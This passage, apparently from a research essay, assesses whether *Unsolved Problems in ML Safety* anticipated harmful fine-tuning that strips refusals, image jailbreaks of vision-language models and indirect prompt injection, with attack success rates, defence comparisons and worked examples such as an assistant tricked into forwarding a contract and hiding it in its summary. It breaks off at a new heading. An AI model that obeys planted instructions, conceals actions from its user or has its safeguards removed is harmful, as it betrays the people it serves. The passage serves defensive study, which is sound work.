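Fine-tuning easily cut the refusal rate to nearly 0% with little loss of ability, but making the model more dangerous was harder. The version trained for biology beat o3, a private OpenAI model below the High level, by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. The two were about equal on outside tests. Extra training in hacking raised scores on professional-level competition problems only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3.

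OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High capability level, and the company released it. OpenAI based the decision on the limits of the model's abilities, because it had just shown that fine-tuning could remove the model's refusals.

Such a test shows only what the testers managed to do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little specialised data and used simple tools, so a real attacker might get further. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing open models, since a series of small increases could still add up to a dangerous one. They wrote that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

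The practice has since become standard advice. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) treats worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning as necessary before an open release. It also says developers should consider the full range of models that others might make from theirs.

### The grade: adjacent

The table compares the threat with the closest wording in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

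| Part | Harmful fine-tuning | Closest wording in the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Someone who downloads the model, or a customer of a fine-tuning service | "Malicious actors", in no particular position |
| Goal | A capable model that no longer refuses | Harmful or illegal content, in the subsection on unexpected capabilities |
| Access | The parameters, or a service that trains on uploaded data | None |
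| Permitted actions | Training the finished model further | Fine-tuning a leading model for hacking, in the subsection on cybersecurity |
| Budget | As little as ten examples and $0.20 | None for the fine-tuning itself |

The grade is "adjacent" because the agenda describes both fine-tuning a model and obtaining harmful content from one, but doesn't connect them. In one subsection, a hacker fine-tunes a model. In another, a user obtains harmful content by careful prompting. Neither the hacker nor the user removes a safeguard.

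The best argument for "covered" is the line about hacking. Safeguards now block help with hacking, so a generous scorer could say the passage describes both the goal and the action, which would be enough for the higher grade. The passage also mentions a lower barrier to entry, which hints at a small budget.

However, the passage describes making a model better at something dangerous, which is the second of the aims that Wallace and colleagues distinguish, rather than removing its refusals. The remedies Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend there are also meant to protect the victims of hacking, so a researcher who followed that advice would not have tried to make a model harder to retrain.

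One could argue for "absent" because fine-tuning was already routine in 2021 and other people had already warned of its misuse. On this view, a hacker who fine-tunes a model that has no safeguards is customising a tool rather than attacking a model. The agenda would then get credit only for the goal, and "adjacent" requires more than one part.

That reading is too harsh on the agenda's discussion of unwanted abilities. The agenda expressed doubt that developers could tell a missing ability from a hidden one, which is close to the diagnosis Kuo and colleagues reached in 2026. It also recommended the kind of preventive training that *Deep Ignorance* tries. It anticipated the weakness better than it anticipated the attacker who would exploit it.

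None of the agenda's stated assumptions has clearly failed. The gpt-oss tests give little support to the idea that fine-tuning a model for hacking would sharply lower the barrier to entry, but they covered only one model, and the agenda had called the risk speculative. Its advice on private models has held up less well. It suggested that defending a model might be practical if outsiders "can only" query it, but a fine-tuning service also lets them change the model's behavior, even though its parameters stay secret.

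## Did the agenda foresee images that defeat a language model's safeguards?

GPT-3 accepted only text, so in 2021 a doctored picture was mainly a problem for image classifiers. Within two years, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Flamingo could take pictures as well as words, which would let a blind user, for example, ask what a photograph showed. Picture input also gave people another way to attack the language model.

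An attacker can alter an image's pixels, often too subtly for a person to notice, or add readable words to the image. An attacker can also misdirect somebody else's agent by placing an image where the agent will see it, such as on a web page.

A vision-language model is usually a language model with an image component attached. The image component turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a connector converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer based on both the picture and the user's text.

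Pixels are easier to attack than words because they can change gradually. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly and, with white-box access, calculate whether that makes a harmful answer more likely. Text can't be adjusted this way because a language model reads it as tokens from a fixed list, with nothing in between. An attacker also has far more possible images than texts to choose from. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculated that an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible versions. Such an image takes up the space of 32 tokens in one of the models they studied, and 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary allow only 10¹²⁸ combinations.

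Safety training had mostly used text. The open chatbot Vicuna learned from written conversations to refuse requests. MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, combines an unchanged Vicuna with an image component.

### Altered pictures against open models

Carlini, one of the agenda's four authors, helped to demonstrate the attack in June 2023. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, because the public could not yet send pictures to GPT-4. The attacker had white-box access and altered pictures to make each model produce particular abusive phrases, which worked every time.

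Text attacks did much worse, succeeding against Vicuna in at most 8% of attempts. To check whether Vicuna's safeguards were strong or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues tested the attack methods on an older model, GPT-2, using cases where a brute-force search had already found a text that worked. The better method found one in only 11.1% of these cases. They concluded that the text attacks were too weak to show whether a model was safe, and conjectured that stronger ones would succeed. Zou and colleagues produced a stronger attack later that year, and it worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

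The harm in these experiments was mild. The models were small, and they produced abuse that anyone could find online and poor advice about crime.

Qi, who also led the 2023 fine-tuning study, and colleagues looked for a single picture that would work with many requests. They also had white-box access to three open models, and found that one altered picture could make a model comply with kinds of request they had not designed the picture for. With an ordinary picture, MiniGPT-4 already gave harmful answers to requests about violence and crime in 50.1% of tries, and an altered picture raised this to 84.0%. The effect was clearer in a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, which had stronger safety training. On prompts meant to provoke toxic text, its share of toxic outputs rose from 9.2% to 52.3%.

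Both teams used a standard technique from research on small-perturbation attacks. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had advised researchers not to focus too heavily on these attacks, but because of that research, the field already had a way to test the new models.

The same research was less useful for defence. Many of its defences assume that an attacker makes only small changes, but Qi and colleagues point out that a user who wants to jailbreak a model need not keep the change small. The agenda had made the same point about malware authors. Most of these defences also assume a fixed set of labels, whereas a language model's answers are open-ended. Qi and colleagues had more success with a filter that adds noise to a picture and then reconstructs it. In most tests the filter brought toxic output back close to its usual level, though they warned that an adaptive attack might defeat it.

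### Why the pictures rarely worked on other models

Outsiders usually attack a private model with an input they prepared on an open one. This approach had worked against image classifiers and for text jailbreaks.

Qi and colleagues reported that images made to attack one model had some effect on others. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's toxic outputs from 9.2% to 17.9%, compared with 52.3% for an image made for LLaVA itself. They reported only the strongest of several attacks for each pair of models, so the results overstate how well a typical attack transfers. The figures also measure toxic text, which doesn't show that a model would give useful answers to harmful requests.

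Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested a much wider range of models, more than 40 in all and all of them open, and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the answers were. Their pictures jailbroke every model they targeted but almost never worked on any other. This held whether or not the two models shared an image component or a language model, and whether or not the language model had received safety training. Making one picture work on eight models at once took about as long as making it work on one, but the picture still failed on models outside the eight.

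The researchers found exceptions only among closely related models. One test used four models that started from the same parameters and differed only in how much extra data their vision training included. An image made for one of them raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the original target. More training on the same data also weakened the attack. When the researchers trained a model for three times as long, its score under attack fell from about 87.5% to about 40%, not far above the 30% it scored with no attack. With access to many models closely related to a target, however, they could get scores near the maximum.

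Schaeffer and colleagues report that their serious efforts to create transferable image jailbreaks largely failed, but they do not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible. Rando and colleagues independently reported a similar failure in 2024.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues offer an explanation. Models trained on similar data learn to give similar answers to the same text, so a text that misleads one may well mislead another. But the models can represent that text internally with very different numbers. A picture reaches the language model through the connector, so altering the picture is more like changing those numbers directly than writing a new text.

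They illustrate this with a simple model that represents an input x as a list of H numbers, φ(x), and multiplies them by weights w to get its output, w·φ(x). If a second model rotates the representation and adjusts its weights to compensate, both models give the same output for every input, so a change to the input affects their outputs equally.

However, an attacker who adds δ directly to the representation shifts the first model's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), where Q is the rotation. If Q is random and δ is the best choice against the first model, the average size of the second shift is about √(2/(πH)) times that of the first. For a representation of H = 4,096 numbers, that is about 1.2%, and the second shift is equally likely to help the attacker or the defender.

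Real models are not exact rotations of one another, but the experiments fit the explanation. Gupta and colleagues made text jailbreaks for pairs of vision-language models, and these worked every time on some other models but never on others. Image attacks transferred only when the models' internal representations were very similar. Rosati and colleagues' challenge to filtered training data depends on a similar point, but here the differences between models help the defender.

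For a private model, keeping the parameters secret therefore gives some protection against altered images. This supports the agenda's suggestion that developers may be able to defend such a model against attackers who don't query it. The protection may not last, since *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports image jailbreaks that transfer between models. A company that builds a private product on an open model may also give attackers a closely related model on which to test their attacks.

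### Pictures that contain words

Secrecy helps much less against readable text, because the attacker only needs the model to read the picture correctly. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on models that combine several kinds of input, distinguishes such text from altered pixels. In one example, a hotel photograph contains text that a person would not see, and the model reads it and writes hate speech instead of describing the hotel. A written label had already fooled an image model in 2021, but a language model may also treat the words as an instruction.

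OpenAI tests its models with pictures and text that together make a prohibited request. Its August safety document, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 98.6% of such requests involving hate, 95.0% involving extremism and 92.3% involving self-harm. OpenAI ran these tests without the additional filters it uses in its products. In September, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra generally did better.

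Other companies' models have been less consistent. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) compared seven models in January. The project's web page, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, lists a safe rate of 92.14% for GPT-5.2 on tests that combine pictures and text, and much lower rates for Grok 4.1 Fast and Doubao 1.8. Scores fell as low as 44% on memes, where the harm is often implicit and depends on cultural knowledge.

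A model can fail these tests just because it misses what a picture and a caption mean together. The figures do not separate out the effect of altered pixels, so we can't use them to determine whether the 2023 attacks would work on current models if attackers had the models' parameters.

### Agents that look at screens

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and deciding where to click or what to type. With these agents, the attacker is usually a third party who controls something on the screen, and the victim is the agent's user.

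*VPI-Bench* (2025) tested such agents by planting instructions in what they saw on five platforms, including Amazon, the BBC and an email service. On Amazon, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to follow the planted instructions in 5.56% of cases and succeeded in 4.44%. The newer Sonnet 3.7 tried in 47.78% and succeeded in 31.67%, so newer models were not necessarily safer. Agents that worked through a browser typically tried to follow the instructions every time on Amazon, Booking and the BBC.

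In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) attacked open agents with altered image patches and tracked each attack's effect on the computer. Across 600 cases, the attack succeeded in 84.5% when judged by the model's output, but in only 20.3% when judged by what the agent did. For the attack to take effect, the agent's software has to turn the output into a valid action, and that action has to work. The 2023 studies measured only what the models wrote, and a similar measure here would have overstated the attack's practical success about fourfold.

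More recent commercial models resist planted instructions better. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 attacks on agents that wrote code, used tools or operated computers. In that test, OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure combines all three types of work, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining risk comes from images. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a similar Gray Swan test.

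Developers can also restrict what a misled agent can do. Sun and colleagues compared 15 defences and found that such restrictions protected more consistently than changes to the model. They measured protection with an index they devised, so the ranking needs independent testing.

### Do extra inputs help the defender?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* counted a car's several cameras as an advantage for the defender. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2023 that new kinds of input, such as audio, could introduce new weaknesses. The two claims are compatible because a car's cameras all supply the same kind of input.

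A car's cameras view the same road, so if one shows a stop sign and another shows an empty pole, the car has reason to distrust at least one of them. But a photograph and the request typed below it need not agree, since a user may ask for a poem, a translation or a recipe, so a mismatch between them is not a sign of an attack.

Suppose a system has three inputs and an attacker has a 30% chance of fooling each one, independently of the others. If the system acts only when all three agree, the attacker must fool them all, and the chance of success is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If any one input can change the system's behaviour by itself, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. Having several inputs can therefore help either the defender or the attacker, depending on how the system combines them. Real inputs are rarely independent, however, and a single altered road sign might fool every camera at once.

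Whether comparing inputs can expose an attack also depends on who controls them. A user trying to jailbreak a chatbot supplies both the picture and the text, and can make them match if that helps. A computer-using agent could compare a screenshot with the page's underlying text, much as a car compares images from its cameras. This might expose an altered advertisement on a legitimate website, but not an attack by someone who wrote the whole page.

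The agenda's claim is therefore reasonable for its own example of a self-driving car. But the agenda did not consider systems in which each new input can carry a separate message, so a researcher who relied on that passage might have expected image input to make a language model safer.

### Scoring altered pictures

The 2023 studies supply the threat model for this comparison.

| Part | Altered pictures that jailbreak a model | Closest wording in the agenda |
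|---|---|---|
| Identity | A user of the model | Someone who submits an altered image to a copyright detector |
| Goal | An answer that the safeguards should prevent | A wrong label or an undetected copy |
| Access | The model's internals | Full access to a neural network |
| Permitted actions | Altering a picture, slightly or visibly | Small changes, visible changes, rotations and new distortions |
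| Budget | Enough computing to attack a small open model | None for an attacker with full access |

The agenda's grade for this attack is "covered". Its subsection on adversarial robustness describes an attacker with the same identity, access and permitted actions as one who uses images to defeat a language model's safeguards, but with a different goal. The agenda discusses harmful content from language models in another subsection.

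The five parts describe the attacker but not the type of system under attack. This favours the agenda here, since a stricter scorer could object that a copyright detector is very different from a chatbot. However, Carlini and colleagues needed only a standard image-attack technique to break the new models. A researcher who had followed the agenda's advice to study visible changes as well as small ones would have been well prepared to investigate those models.

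Attacks that use readable text in pictures would count only as "adjacent", because the agenda describes image attacks that make a system misjudge what it sees but none that work because the system reads a picture correctly.

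## Did the agenda foresee instructions hidden in what an agent reads?

Readable text in a picture is one form of indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. More often the material is ordinary text, such as an email, a web page or a code comment.

Suppose Maria runs a small company and has an AI assistant that can read her email, open her files and send messages. She asks it to summarise the morning's mail. One message from a stranger looks like a routine enquiry but also tells the assistant to forward Maria's latest contract to the stranger. The assistant treats that sentence as part of its job and sends the contract. It then gives Maria a normal summary that doesn't mention this.

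The attacker who hides the instructions never types anything into the assistant and may not know which model it runs on. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's safeguards, but in this attack the user is the victim and wants the model to behave properly.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to protect Maria, because forwarding a contract isn't harmful, and she might ask for it herself tomorrow. The wording of an instruction isn't enough to tell whether it is an attack. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If a user wants a summary of the document, the sentence is only something to report, but it is a legitimate instruction if the user wants the agent to do what the document says.

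### Instructions and data

Databases once had a similar problem. A website that looks up customers by name might build a database command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. If the visitor types a piece of a command instead of a name, the database may carry it out. This is called SQL injection, after the language used to write database commands. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command.

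A language model has no separate channel of this kind. The developer's instructions, Maria's request and the stranger's email all become one sequence of tokens, and the model computes the probability of each possible next token given everything before it. Nothing in this calculation separates instructions from the material the model is meant to work on. Developers can put labels around outside text and train the model to give that text less weight, but the labels are also tokens, and the training only makes some continuations less likely.

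Computer security already had a name, "confused deputy", for a privileged program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept statistics about its own use and the company kept its billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

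According to Hardy, the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to show whose authority it was using for each file. Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no customer had one for the billing records.

Maria's assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It has her authority to send files, and it uses that authority to follow a stranger's directions. But the compiler's two masters communicated with it in fixed ways that engineers could separate, while Maria and the stranger both write to the assistant in ordinary English.

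### From the first examples to the indirect form

In September 2022, three months after the agenda's final revision, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a text but followed instructions in it instead. On 12 September, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

Within days, strangers hijacked a recruitment company's GPT-3 Twitter bot, which replied to posts about remote work. They embarrassed the company by getting the bot to reveal its instructions and post a threat against the president. The AI Incident Database's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) lists Willison's account under this incident. The attack was direct prompt injection, since the attackers wrote to the bot themselves.

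Willison hoped that developers could send a model its instructions and its data separately, as they do with databases. One version of GPT-3 already had separate fields for the two, but injections still worked in the data field. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* to having "no idea how to reliably beat" it. By April 2023, Willison thought this separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the language model designs of the time.

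*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues) described indirect prompt injection in February 2023. According to the paper, researchers had previously assumed that a model's attacker was also its user. Companies were now connecting models to search engines, documents and email, so an attacker could put instructions where a model was likely to read them while handling someone else's request.

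Greshake and colleagues showed that this worked on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. When a user opened Bing Chat beside a web page, hidden text on the page could control the assistant's behaviour. They also attacked code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. They listed possible consequences including data theft, fraud, false summaries, and messages that make one email assistant pass the attack on to others. Their demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed.

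They compared the attack with earlier work on backdoors and found that it needed less technical skill, less money and almost no knowledge of the model. They thought it might be in an area that "the ML security research community might have ignored so far". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is part of the research that remark describes.

### Attacks on working products

Later demonstrations used products with access to private data. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 attack by the security company Invariant Labs on an assistant connected to WhatsApp. If the user had also connected a harmless-looking tool from the attacker, the attack could send the user's entire message history to the attacker's phone number. Asking the user to approve each tool would not have prevented this, because the attack used the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already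 approved.

Chang and colleagues analysed six publicly documented attacks on deployed systems. One attack planted a lasting instruction in the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An assistant that has stored a malicious rule may treat it as trusted guidance in a later session, long after the document that carried it was closed.

Researchers carried out many of the best-known attacks to expose a weakness rather than to steal. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days, all through the same underlying flaw. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were also developing tools for attacking agents this way. The security company Check Point, whose figures SmarterArticles cites, recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections between March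 and May 2026, to almost 1% of all the prompts it observed. Those figures count attempts rather than successful thefts, and Check Point has an interest in reporting large numbers because it sells protection.

### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a large public competition. Gray Swan ran the competition with British and American government institutes and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. Agents used tools such as email or shopping services in 18 of them, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in eight.

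In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task and the contestant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or part of a web page. The contestant had to make the agent take a specific action that would hurt the user. In one, the agent marked a message about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide what had happened, since users rarely read the full record of an agent's actions.

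The competition drew 464 contestants, who made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model failed at least some of the time. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, followed by two other Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and highest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The main rounds had 37 scenarios. Contestants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

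More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak correlation of −0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Attack success depended more on which company had trained the model.

Unlike Maria's stranger, the contestants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning in most models, to be fair to models without it. One model they later tested both ways did somewhat better with reasoning.

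Even a low success rate can matter to someone who receives a lot of hostile mail. If each of 200 malicious messages had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since many repeat the same idea. However, contestants' total successes rose roughly in proportion to their attempts for every model, with no sign that they were running out of attacks that worked.

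### Tests of defences, and newer models

While Dziemian and colleagues compared models, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared defences in *AutoDojo*, first released in June 2026. They tested ten defences on five main models, using simulated tasks such as banking, travel and shopping. Earlier tests had mostly used a fixed set of planted texts, which a defence can learn to recognise. In *AutoDojo* the attacker can revise the text a few times, but learns only whether each version worked. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

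| Defence | Fixed attack | Revised attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter are filters that look for planted instructions in what the agent reads, while DRIFT mainly restricts what the agent may do. PIGuard appeared perfect against the fixed attack but let through more than a quarter of the revised attacks.

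Ma and colleagues also found that agents are more vulnerable when users leave more decisions to them. They compared three kinds of request. Some specify everything, such as changing an address to one the user supplies. Others leave out details, such as paying a bill whose amount is in a file. The most open requests leave the action itself to outside material, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With no defence and the fixed attack, GPT-4o-mini failed on 87.5% of cases with the most open requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. These open requests are also among the most useful, because people use agents largely to avoid spelling everything out.

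These percentages are much higher than the competition's partly because the competition divided successes by all attempts, including beginners' failed experiments, while *AutoDojo* reports how the best text from each search performed. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found an average of 19.6% across 19 models doing long command-line tasks. Individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, and several were small or old, so the average is weak evidence about the best products.

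Developers' own tests suggest that newer models resist attacks better, especially direct attacks from the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT-5.6. The Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Terra and Luna failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of the indirect attacks. The direct and indirect tests used different situations, so the gap is not an exact measure of relative difficulty.

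OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol, which is consistent with Astra's better result in Gray Swan's test of agents. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model up to that point on an outside test of indirect injection. The trend is encouraging, but the companies choose which tests to report, and none of these results shows that the risk is zero.

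### Training, filtering and limiting what an agent may do

One remedy is to train the model to ignore planted instructions. In December 2025, OpenAI found a new class of attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser through internal testing. It responded by training a model against such attacks and strengthening the safeguards around it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). But OpenAI warned that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon.

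The large differences between companies in the 2026 competition are good evidence that training helps. But the 13 models that contestants broke included Meta's SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection. Training on more attacks does not always help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reported in November on research in which it left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

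A second remedy is to detect injections before the agent reads them. Chang and colleagues' example shows why this is difficult, since a filter that is given only the document can't determine whether the user wanted the agent to follow it. The filters in *AutoDojo* also removed material that the agent needed. Even with no attack under way, PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by between a quarter and a half. When Nguyen and colleagues tested general-purpose safety filters on a difficult subset of their cases, about 44% of attacks still succeeded. Adding warnings to the agent's own instructions worked better on such cases, reducing the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though for some models it also made the agent less useful.

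The third remedy limits what a model can do if an injection fools it. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025 and Carlini helped design. It tracks where each piece of information came from and keeps untrusted content out of consequential actions. In Maria's case, the stranger's message could still distort the summary, but the system would not send the contract to an address the stranger supplied.

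Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of their five models. If Maria asks her assistant to pay a bill, the payee and the amount come from the bill, which somebody else wrote. A system that never lets outside text decide where money goes can't complete the payment without further help from her.

Other designs interfered less with ordinary tasks but gave less protection. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent, which limits an agent to the tools a request seems to need, and ROPE, which checks whether sensitive details came from the user, each reduced completion by at most seven points. Attacks on all three designs succeeded at most 11% of the time on each kind of request, including the open ones on which the filters failed. Ma and three coauthors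 of *AutoDojo* also helped design ROPE, so its result needs independent confirmation.

These designs depend on correctly labeling material as trusted or untrusted. They don't help much if a dishonest coworker writes the message, because the system labels coworkers' messages as trusted. Chang and colleagues add that memory can defeat the tracking. If an assistant saves a stranger's instruction as a note to itself, the note may later count as trusted, so the system also has to control what enters memory.

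### Can anyone remove the flaw?

The most prominent pessimistic argument comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), by its technical director for platforms research, David C, warns security staff against treating the two attacks alike. Programmers stopped most SQL injection by enforcing the distinction between commands and data. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction to enforce, so prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

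David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could repair Hardy's compiler, but on this view they can only reduce how often a model is confused and how much damage follows. Training and labels make an attack harder, but the most important protections are ordinary software rules that restrict the system's actions. One simple rule is that a model reading a message should have no more power than its sender. Maria's assistant then couldn't open her contracts while handling the stranger's email. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

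The best reply is that a permanent flaw in the model need not be a permanent flaw in the product. Let p be the chance that a planted instruction misleads the model, and q the chance that the surrounding software then permits the harmful action. The attack succeeds with probability pq. The NCSC argues that p will never reach zero, but for some actions q can be zero, whatever the model does. If the software gives Maria's assistant no way to send files outside the company, no wording in an email will make it do so. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security tools company Semgrep, makes a similar case for bringing back Hardy's capabilities. Offices use similar safeguards. A clerk may believe a forged letter, but the bank still requires a second signature on a large payment.

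David C would accept much of this, since the NCSC itself advises limiting an agent's actions by design and cites CaMeL as an early example. The remaining dispute is over how much useful work an agent can do under such limits. The evidence from *AutoDojo* favours the NCSC for now, because the strongest protection reduced the agent's usefulness the most, and the requests that leave the most decisions to the agent are the hardest to protect. The reply is stronger for narrow tasks, where the designer can list in advance everything the agent should be able to do.

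The NCSC's argument also concerns current language models. It doesn't rule out a future design that processes instructions and data separately, which Willison wished for in 2022.

### An assistant with a credit card

In a passage on unusual events, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* describes a hypothetical digital assistant much like Maria's. It can pay for flights by credit card but picks the wrong destination. The assistant is competent and has the user's authority to spend money, and it makes the mistake without anyone tricking it.

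The agenda discusses attackers separately, in its subsection on cybersecurity, where "malicious actors" take control of autonomous systems by exploiting flaws in the ordinary software around them. It never suggests that someone might take control of the flight assistant by writing something for it to read. Ma and colleagues come close to making that connection with their travel tasks, and they give a hotel review as an example of something an attacker might write.

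| Part | Indirect prompt injection | Closest wording in the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A third party who writes something the agent will read | "Malicious actors", in no particular position |
| Goal | Making the agent use its user's authority for the attacker | Control of an autonomous system |
| Access | Any outside material the agent reads | Data that a system encounters during use |
| Permitted actions | Planting instructions in that material | Exploiting flaws in ordinary software |
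| Budget | The ability to write and post a message | None |

The grade is "adjacent" because the agenda describes only parts of the attack. Its cybersecurity subsection describes the attacker's goal, and its subsection on unusual events describes the attacker's access. No passage describes both, and none describes the attacker's action.

A case for "covered" rests on one sentence, which suggests defending adaptive systems against "poisoned data encountered during deployment". The sentence is about models that keep learning while in use, where bad data corrupts what they learn, though a generous scorer could find both the access and the action in it. A planted instruction works even on a model that doesn't learn during use. A researcher who followed the suggestion would have protected the learning process but would not have restricted the agent's permission to send email. The sentence better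 fits the attack on Copilot's memory, where the planted text does change how the system behaves later.

Taking over a computer through a software flaw and writing a persuasive email can both let an outsider direct a system that belongs to somebody else, and the agenda clearly stated that goal. A harsher scorer might still say "absent", because the two methods have little in common. The agenda also identified part of the cause, which is that machine learning systems "exhibit neither modularity nor encapsulation", meaning that engineers can't divide them into sealed parts as they do with ordinary programs. This is close to the NCSC's diagnosis, although the agenda used it to explain why errors are hard to locate.

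Some of the agenda's advice would have helped against hidden instructions anyway. It recommended monitoring agents for unexpected activity and deciding when to stop them, and it called for agents that obey constraints and prefer reversible actions. It proposed these measures to address badly specified goals and unintended side effects, but a rule that makes an assistant ask before sending a contract works whether the assistant is acting on a mistake or on an attacker's instructions.

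The agenda also suggested that it may be practical to defend a private model against attackers who can query it only a few times or not at all. That suggestion has held up less well. A company may let only its own staff use an assistant, but if the assistant reads the company's mail, anyone with an email address can supply part of its input. An attacker can develop the message on other models before sending it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on every model, the share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on the open model Qwen3 VL. Those figures include attacks that contestants had developed on the same model, so they somewhat overstate the danger from an attacker who never queries the target. They still show that restricting who may use an agent is not enough to protect it.

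## Did the agenda foresee attacks made of many weak queries?

Companies that keep a model private usually sell access to it, so an attacker can query it like any other customer. The attacker can send many queries that each achieve very little, so they don't need one input that reliably works.

An attack made of many weak queries can work by repetition or by decomposition. In repetition, the attacker makes the same harmful request many times. Each attempt will probably fail, but one success is enough. In decomposition, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless and combines the answers.

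### One success in a thousand tries

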